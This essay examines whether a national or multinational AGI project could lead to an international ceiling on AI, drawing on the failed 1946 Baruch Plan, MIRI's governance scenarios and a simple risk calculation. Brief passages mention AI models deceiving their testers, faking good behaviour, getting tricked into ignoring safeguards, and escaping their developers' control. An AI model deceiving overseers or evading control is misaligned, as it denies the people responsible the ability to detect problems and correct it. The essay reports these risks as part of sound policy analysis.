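Shared ownership helps most by reducing the risk of dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that whoever controls the first AGI project chooses which values and instructions its AI follows. If the AI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, the project might become powerful enough to act as a world government, and a single authoritarian leader could then take control of everything. A coalition is safer because each member fears the others and will insist on checks, and because it is unlikely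 that most of its leaders want to be dictators.

MacAskill also expects a shared project to seem more legitimate and to share its benefits more widely. If members combined their resources, the project might have a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But involving more governments would add bureaucracy, which could make the project slower or less competent, and more people who might leak the weights. A shared project could raise or lower the risk of losing control of the AI, depending on whether members used the extra time.

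The United States would give up some freedom of action in a shared project, but it would get help with the costs, a more secure supply of chips, and foreign researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but he expects them to become more believable if governments think superintelligence is close.

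MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable at all. He writes in the notes to the Forethought essay that he now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for any monopoly, national or shared.

If governments create a joint project, the founders other than the United States should negotiate for a say over training runs before they commit their chips and money, because that is when the United States would need them most. Once it had an AGI that could design chips and run factories, it might not need them at all.

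## What followed the original Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project led to talks about putting atomic energy under international control, which failed. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The Manhattan Project is the only case in which a country finished a crash program for a revolutionary weapon and then offered to hand the results to an international body.

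### A secret partnership

Britain began its own bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, in 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). In August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to combine it with the American project, because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic during a war would have been wasteful.

Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), the United States and Britain would not use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Neither would tell a third country about the work unless both agreed. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the program of work and divide up scarce materials. On paper, the consent requirement gave Britain a veto over using the bomb, which is more power than any single American ally would get from its vote in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan. But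 scientists would share information about the large plants only under case-by-case arrangements, and Churchill let the American president decide what Britain would gain commercially after the war.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating with it before anyone had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the period for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Bohr gave no details of how control would work. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt when they met, but Roosevelt mainly came to suspect that he was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Under the Quebec terms, Churchill's opposition was enough to block the idea.

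In June 1945, the Franck Report, written by project scientists in Chicago led by James Franck, warned of a nuclear arms race. It argued that the United States couldn't keep the science secret for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an agreement to control nuclear weapons harder to reach. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. The government rejected the advice, and at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman avoided telling Stalin plainly about the bomb. Stalin already knew about the project from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team. Nobody can know whether approaching Stalin earlier about an agreement would have worked, but it would have come before he started his own crash program that August.

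### An authority that would own the uranium

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee that asked five consultants to write one. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Another consultant, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the bomb laboratory, did much of the drafting. They finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

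Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a good inspection system but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone would fail. Most of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. They might not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar method, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Any country that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

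The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work. It would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out all weapons research. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. (A fixed cap on AI training works the same way.) The Authority's research would also help its staff recognise new dangers.

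All this relied on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb or a large amount of nuclear power without uranium. The consultants wrote that control would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had worked as well. They also relied on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs so that countries could safely have it for power stations. They admitted that someone with enough skill could reverse it. Other scientists soon criticised them for depending on it, and it never worked as they had hoped.

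The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed and countries seized the plants on their territory. The transition to this arrangement was the hard part. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and weapons last. The United States would also release its secrets in stages, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year program. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and the consultants pointed out that it would still be ahead if the plan broke down during the transition. The consultants meant this to reassure the United States, but it also gave the Soviet Union a good reason to object.

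### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments, which the consultants had deliberately avoided discussing. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes these punishments as automatic. Baruch's speech of June 14 called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), with no veto to protect them, although each of the five great powers could normally veto such penalties at the United Nations. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. According to Fehner and Gosling, a simple majority would decide instead.

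Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a United Nations vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote wouldn't help. But the Soviet Union saw the United Nations as full of American allies and the veto as its main protection there. Baruch's demand on the veto gained the United States little and alarmed the Soviet Union. It was also hard to drop, because he had told the American public it was essential.

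### Who would give up what first?

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a plan that reversed the order of events.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States keeps them until controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
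| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority runs them | Countries keep them |
| **Violations** | Penalties without a veto | National laws, and a Security Council with the veto |

Baruch's survey would cover every country, but it would expose the Soviet Union much more than the United States. Moscow would have to reveal its uranium deposits, and later its atomic facilities, while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. The Americans could then abandon the process and keep what they had learned. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two weak cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

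The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs within months, before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some in secret. American forces were going home from Europe while Soviet troops remained, so the United States refused to give up its deterrent without adequate controls, according to a history by OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's technical information office.

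The two exchanges were also hard to balance because the United States could rebuild its bombs as long as it kept its plants and experts, but the Soviet Union couldn't take back information about where the mines were. Hardly anyone knew how many bombs the United States had to give up. It had about seven at the end of 1946. In January of that year, military planners had drawn up a war plan that required 196, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the actual size of the stockpile in 1947.

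The Soviet position on inspection softened. In July, Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October, a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspectors. But there was still a dispute over whether a weapons ban or international controls should come first. In 1948, Soviet diplomats still had instructions to treat limits on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

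### The vote, the McMahon Act and the Soviet bomb

At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, places it in the commission.) The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission debated for about another year before a majority of its members backed an American proposal to suspend its work, and the United Nations dissolved it in 1952.

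Meanwhile, the McMahon Act, which moved the project from the Army to civilians, also barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including allies such as Britain and Canada. Truman signed it in August 1946, less than two months after Baruch's speech. Cutting off the allies was easier because Roosevelt and Churchill had hidden an important wartime agreement on atomic cooperation from most policymakers, including Truman, who ignored it when he found out. British scientists had helped the United States when their help was valuable, but Britain had no way to enforce the partnership afterwards. It restarted its own project and tested a bomb in 1952.

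The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American planners. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build one. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. Together the two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

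During the four years of American nuclear monopoly, several generals and journalists called for an attack on the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that no attack came because the public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and planners didn't know where the Soviet plants were or how close the Soviets were to a bomb. An AGI project would be less protected by uncertainty about its location, because the largest data centres are much easier to find.

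### Why did the plan fail?

Holloway's explanation centres on Stalin, who had launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. On this account, Stalin approved inspection proposals because they made a better alternative to Baruch's plan, and he need not have expected or even wanted an agreement. Gromyko said 40 years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin did at the time.

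Baruch's terms probably made less difference than his critics thought, since Stalin would likely have opposed a milder plan too. But American support for an agreement was also weak. Baruch and his team preferred having no agreement to making further concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. This confidence came largely from Groves, who believed the United States could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium ore. He kept that effort secret, so few people could check his reasoning, and secrecy rules silenced experts such as Bush and Conant who disagreed with him. If officials had expected a Soviet bomb in four years, they would have had more reason both to compromise and to attack the Soviet Union.

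Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was disappearing for other reasons. In February 1946, newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring had tried to obtain atomic secrets, and American support for international control fell sharply. The two governments were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have been enough. Inspectors who could see enough to reassure the United States would also have seen enough to help it plan an attack. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as the Soviet Union accepting a junior role or the two countries having similar military power. The Manhattan Project had made similar military power less likely. It gave the United States something to offer, but it also meant that any transition would begin with only the United States holding nuclear weapons.

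### Narrower agreements that lasted

Governments eventually settled for less, creating the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) treats the agency as evidence that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

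The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. Three nuclear-armed countries, India, Israel and Pakistan, never did, and a fourth, North Korea, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

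The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspecting plants that countries own, which the consultants of 1946 thought was hopeless. It has worked better than they would have expected, partly because it requires much less of the great powers, which don't have to open their weapons programs to each other's inspectors. The treaty limits which countries have bombs, but not how powerful those bombs are or how many the five recognised powers build. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, by which time both had large arsenals. An AI treaty on this model would keep most countries out of frontier development but leave the leaders free to continue.

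### How far does the comparison go?

One failure can't show how likely the next attempt is to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs and plans. The most useful evidence is therefore about particular mistakes, such as trusting one man's secret estimate or asking a rival to expose itself first.

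Some differences from 1946 make an AI agreement look easier to reach. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other than they had then and had less directly opposed interests. Stalin also doesn't seem to have feared the bomb much, and he had little reason to think he would lose control of his own weapons. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI would have a reason for restraint that he lacked.

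Other differences make international control of AI harder. Governments owned the nuclear programs of the 1940s and could offer them to an international authority, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Nuclear power stations did not exist yet, so the Authority would have taken over an industry with few customers. A similar authority for AI would have to take systems away from businesses that already depend on them.

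AI is also much easier to copy. Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and controlling them could make new training runs hard to hide, but would do much less to stop someone who had stolen a finished model. Baruch worried that a country might seize a plant and have a bomb within a year, whereas a thief with a copied model and enough chips could be using it the same day.

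## Could a national project be a stepping stone to an international ceiling?

A national project could lead to an international ceiling, but probably only if the government planned for one from the start. A state that ran such a project would know where its chips were and could order its labs to stop, and it might have a lead to bargain with. But racing would push rivals to start their own projects, and the people in charge would have more and more reason to continue. A government could put in place much of what would help a later agreement, such as a register of chips, without racing.

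### Aschenbrenner's two bargains

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, also proposes diplomacy to go with it. The United States would first form a tight alliance of democracies, modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement with Britain, to build superintelligence together. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their role in making chips, and NATO members for their industry. The allies would bring money and talent, and act as a check on how anyone used the result.

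The alliance would then offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, follow safety rules and accept limits on AI with military uses. Aschenbrenner models the offer on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States would win.

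Neither bargain puts a ceiling on the United States. Other countries would stop while the alliance continued to superintelligence under rules it had largely written. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly sets no limit on the arsenals of its five nuclear powers. MIRI's *The Coalition*, which expects the United States and China to lead any halt, also criticizes the analogy to nonproliferation. An American government could use the same bargaining power to offer a ceiling that applied to everyone, but that would be a different plan from Aschenbrenner's.

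Dubach found no coordinated coalition of democracies as of May 2026, so the alliance has not formed either. William MacAskill of Forethought proposes that the allies organise first and then approach Washington as a group, because they would have more bargaining power together and a small group can agree quickly. The McMahon Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the project it had helped to build, which is a good reason for the allies to settle the terms early. But a wider alliance is a step towards a ceiling only if its members want a ceiling, and they might prefer a share in the winning project.

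### Does a lead help to get a deal?

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, makes the best case for keeping a lead. In it, the United States is well ahead of China in 2029 and has much more compute, which would widen the gap. China accepts a deal partly because it expects to fall further behind without one. By the same reasoning, if the United States lost its lead, China would have less to gain from a deal, and one would be harder to get.

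That is an argument for having a lead when talks begin, but not necessarily for a crash program. American companies already have a lead, and other proposals rely on chips for bargaining power. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues that the United States could stop any country from building superintelligence if it had to, because training it takes so much hardware. It proposes that Washington use that power to enforce a deal under which nobody, including the United States, builds superintelligence. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development and should use the threat to get limits on both sides.

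Threats of this kind work only if the other side believes them and also believes that they will stop once it signs. A crash program would make the threats more believable, but it would also make it harder to believe that they would stop. China might agree to limits in exchange for chips, but it would want to know why a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to win now wanted neither side to win.

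A lead could also be used for alignment research. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback in case governments fail to agree on a pause. AI companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research with the most advanced AIs they had, then release a superintelligence just before a less careful competitor could. A government with a national project could do the same. But it could no longer bargain with any part of the lead it had used this way, so it would have to decide fairly early whether it was trying to get a deal or to win as safely as possible.

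### Would it be easier to stop?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, opposes a national project but lists several things such a project would leave in place for a later halt. The government would already have export controls, protection for model weights and algorithms, and good intelligence about other countries' AI. If it had merged the labs, it would also have fewer developers to stop.

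Probably the most practical argument for the stepping stone is that a president can stop a government program with an order, whereas companies have shareholders and lawyers who could fight one. The difference would matter most in an emergency, when even a month-long court case would take too long. With more time, a licensing law could stop five companies as well as one. Regulating American companies first, which Daniel Kokotajlo prefers according to Rodriguez and Cox, would give the government much of the same knowledge and control, and it would show restraint, unlike a crash program.

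Officials might also become more willing to stop once they saw the dangers. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes how this leads to a deal. A series of alarming incidents, which he calls "Mythos moments", convinces Washington that events are out of control. Analysts warn that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone, so the president proposes joint rules. Aschenbrenner also expects frightening AI demonstrations, but in his forecast they make officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project.

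The same kind of event can therefore lead to either policy. Which one may depend largely on whether officials have a workable agreement ready when they become alarmed, and on whether they think the other side is alarmed too. Officials can start talks without a national project. In September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

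People inside a national project would see some evidence before anyone else, such as a model deceiving its testers, but they might not recognise it. MIRI's team points out that advanced AIs may fake good behaviour convincingly, and that a race doesn't leave enough time to notice and solve problems. The project would also have to show Chinese leaders its evidence to persuade them that they faced the same danger, and much of that evidence would be secret.

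### What would keep the race going?

A crash program could set off the Chinese program it was meant to beat. MIRI's team expects China to respond by either joining the race or threatening sabotage. It thinks either response is less likely while American AI development looks like ordinary business, even if the companies are progressing quickly. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that even describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create that contest. It draws on Nathan Sears's argument that governments failed to remove the great threats of the 20th century because they thought more about defending their own nations than about protecting humanity.

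If Aschenbrenner is right that China will race anyway, American restraint would achieve little and could do a lot of harm. But there is little public evidence of a Chinese program so far, and if the United States started a crash program, it could no longer find out whether China would have held back.

Secrecy would make an agreement harder to check. A national project would hide its methods, its best models and perhaps some of its data centres from Chinese spies. Under an agreement, it would then have to open them to Chinese inspectors. If engineers finish the necessary equipment, inspectors could learn how a data centre uses its chips without seeing the model weights. They would be harder to convince that the government had declared everything, because it would have spent years hiding AI research.

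A national project would also change institutions in ways that make stopping harder. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the project had momentum, another enemy to use the bomb against, and leaders who wanted to show results. An AGI project would have a bigger budget and probably more contractors, and its leaders would have been promoted for going fast. Many of them would lose their jobs or influence if it stopped.

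A country that is winning may also see no reason to stop. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk of extinction. Kokotajlo gives two reasons why the leading country might still want limits. Its AI might turn on it, and AI might help a president become a dictator. Neither was a serious risk with nuclear weapons. Members of Congress who understood this would have reason to want a ceiling even if the United States were far ahead, though the president would have less reason to worry about the second risk.

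### MIRI's national project scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In its "US National Project" scenario, the government first helps companies with security and controls exports, then takes charge of AI development, perhaps by merging the developers or backing a single one. The project tries to keep powerful AI away from rivals and terrorists while building better AI itself. It automates AI research and reaches superintelligence. If the superintelligence "miraculously" does what its makers intend, the United States uses it to gain a decisive military advantage. The country can then shut down other projects and perhaps force other countries to accept its rules.

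In one sense this would end in an international ceiling, because nobody else could build a dangerous AI. But one country would have imposed the ceiling after building the kind of AI it was meant to prevent.

MIRI's team thinks the project would probably fail before it got that far, and lists seven ways this could happen:

- The American lead is too small, or disappears.
- Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous AI.
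- Rivals sabotage the project or go to war over it.
- Progress stalls because the project runs out of compute or its methods stop working.
- The project loses control of its AI.
- Superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
- Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government is too afraid of abuse to use it.

Two possible outcomes would be bad for a government that wanted dominance but would make an international ceiling easier to agree on. If AI progress stalled, negotiators would have more time. If superintelligence couldn't defeat a nuclear power, the United States would have less to gain by going on alone.

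The team also rates each scenario on four dangers, including a bad "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies lead, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
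| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements and don't come from a model. They make a national project look worse than the present arrangement on war and lock-in, better on misuse, and no better on loss of control. Someone who thought a merged project would be much more careful than competing companies would rate it better on loss of control, and might reach a different conclusion.

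If there is a national project, the team would like its leaders to eventually decide that their strategy is too dangerous and switch to working on the technology for enforcing a worldwide halt. The team doesn't claim to know how to bring this about. Its agenda includes the questions of what warning signs the leaders should look for, who should have the authority to decide, and how to give the leaders a reason to switch when they might have to give up power. The team suggests one early warning sign: developers can't stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In that case, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties.

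### Why MIRI would build an "Off Switch" first

MIRI's team wants governments to build an "Off Switch" instead of a national project. The Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions they would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments wouldn't have to use it at once or agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. An official who worried only about terrorists could support it too. Governments could use it to contain an emergency, then for a pause of months or years, and finally for a halt that might last decades.

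The team prefers to reach a halt this way partly because a treaty could apply the same rules to every member, whereas a halt that followed an American victory would depend on American power. Starting early would also avoid the most dangerous part of the national route, when the project is close to superintelligence and has not decided whether to stop.

The precedents are not very strong. The team cites the ban on biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It admits that such cases often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful before it reaches the ceiling. It also accepts that central control of compute could help a dictator.

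Having a switch to halt AI development doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The agenda says that the United States, the United Nations Security Council or a group of countries might control the switch. If the United States controlled it alone, other countries might see little difference between the switch and a national project. If the Security Council controlled it, any of the five permanent members could normally veto a halt.

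### What would make a ceiling more likely?

A public commitment would help if it specified the capability level at which the project would stop and what would happen then. China could not tell from a promise to "develop AI safely" whether it was in danger. MIRI's team raises the idea of aiming for one particular strategic capability instead of superintelligence, which might let the project stop with less intelligent AI. That would reduce the risk of losing control, but a capability such as near-perfect missile defence would alarm rivals just as much. The commitment would therefore have to rule out a decisive military advantage as well as superintelligence.

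Rivals would have little reason to believe this without inspections, which take time to prepare. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. If both estimates are roughly right, a government that waited for talks before starting work on inspections would lose its lead before the inspections were ready. To avoid this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving an AGI project its own team to develop ways of checking compliance with a future agreement. The project could also build monitoring equipment into its data centres from the start and let foreign inspectors test it at a site that did no secret work.

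The right size for the lead is harder to determine. If it is too small, pausing is too risky for the United States, and China may expect to win. If it is very large, China has a strong reason to want a deal, but the United States has less reason to offer one, and China might attack instead. Both governments might prefer a ceiling if the lead were somewhere in between, but neither could measure that range well, and during an intelligence explosion the lead might stay within it for only weeks.

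The two sides would also have to agree on what happened to the American lead afterwards. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A is attractive to China because it lets Chinese companies see American algorithms and catch up, and that this would also make it unacceptable in Washington. If the deal kept a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. One possible compromise is to close the gap in stages, each depending on successful inspections. Neither side would get what it wanted at first, but each would have something to lose if the deal broke down.

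Finally, the project would need a stated trigger for handing over control. The American plan of 1946 set no date for this. A date is easy to check but might come too late, which is a problem with the Forethought plan's deadline of five years after AGI. A capability test would follow the technology more closely. For example, the project might have to accept joint control once its AI could do half of the work of AI research. But the people running the test would know that a positive result would end their project, so experts from other countries would need to run it too. The trigger also has to come before the project's lead becomes decisive, because afterwards nobody could make the leading country keep its promise.

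Allies could enforce a trigger if they held part of the key to the model weights or could switch off some of the data centres, as MacAskill proposes. That might stop an American president from ignoring the date. It would reassure China less, because China would have no such control and would be relying on America's allies.

### How likely would a ceiling have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much a national project would have to improve the chance of a ceiling to be worth its extra danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is:

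- 15% under a ceiling
- 50% with neither a ceiling nor a national project
- 60% in a national race that never leads to a ceiling

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a ceiling without a national project. The 15% is Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, and the other figures are only for illustration.

Without a national project, the total risk is:

0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 50% = 46.5%

If a national project comes first and has a chance p of leading to a ceiling, the total risk is:

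p × 15% + (1 − p) × 60% = 60% − 45% × p

This is below 46.5% only when p is above 13.5 ÷ 45, or 30%. The national project would therefore have to more than triple the chance of a ceiling to reduce the risk.

More generally, let C be the risk under a ceiling, N the risk with neither, R the risk in a national race, and q the chance of a ceiling without a national project. The threshold is:

p = (R − N + q × (N − C)) ÷ (R − C)

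The table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a ceiling needed |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 30% |
| 5% chance of a ceiling without a national project | 26% |
| 20% chance of a ceiling without a national project | 38% |
| National race carries a 70% risk | 43% |
| National race carries a 50% risk, the same as no project | 10% |
| National race carries a 45% risk | None |
| A ceiling reached after a race carries a 25% risk | 39% |

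The threshold depends mostly on whether a national race is more dangerous than the private race it would replace. If the national race carried a 45% risk, the project would lower the risk even if it never led to a ceiling, so its supporters wouldn't need the stepping-stone argument. They might defend a figure like that by citing better security and an end to competition among American companies. MIRI's ratings for war and lock-in suggest instead that a national race would be more dangerous than the private one.

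The last row matters because a ceiling set after a race may be worse than one set before it. Countries would have more chips and more powerful algorithms by then, and perhaps stolen copies of each other's models. The world would also have faced the risk from the race for longer.

Even a 30% chance is demanding, because four things have to go right. The project has to avoid war and keep control of its AI until there is a deal, its leaders have to offer a ceiling that applies to them too, the rival has to accept, and each side has to be able to check that the other complies. If these steps were independent, each would need about a 74% chance (0.74^4 ≈ 0.30). At 60% each, the total would be 13%, barely more than the 10% without a project. But the steps would affect each other. Good inspections would make a deal easier both to offer and to accept, so work on inspections could raise the total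 more than this calculation suggests.

### What could a government build now?

A government that hasn't decided between a race and a ceiling could start with measures that both require, most clearly chip tracking. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments track advanced chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The same records would help keep chips from rivals in a race and help inspectors look for undeclared data centres under a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls or repeal them. Half-enforced controls are poor preparation for a treaty because smuggled chips would be the hardest for inspectors to trace.

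Security is also useful for both, but it matters what the government hides. Protecting model weights keeps a lead in a race and stops thieves from getting around a ceiling. Hiding the number of chips or the size of training runs would make a ceiling much harder to check. MIRI's team notes a similar problem with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if countries can see each other's progress. A government could keep the weights secret while publishing where its large data centres are and how much power they use. The newsletter also recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to grow into a wider war.

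A national project and a treaty would also both need good tests of what AI can do, the project to decide when to pause and the treaty to define the ceiling. Kokotajlo wants the government to develop its own AI expertise and to protect whistleblowers, who could report a result that a company or a national project would rather not disclose.

He also suggests limiting how companies use their compute, for example by requiring 80% to serve customers and allowing only 20% for research. This would slow the race at home. It would also help officials prepare to enforce a treaty, because they would have to learn to tell research from ordinary use inside a working data centre while companies looked for ways to fool them. Without that experience at home, American inspectors would have trouble doing the same work in China.

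Merging the labs, paying for much larger training runs and moving the research to secret sites would mostly help with a race. A government could postpone these steps until it had tried to negotiate. It might lose a few months of its lead, which would matter a great deal if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive. But the chip records, tests and inspection equipment would still be useful if the talks failed.
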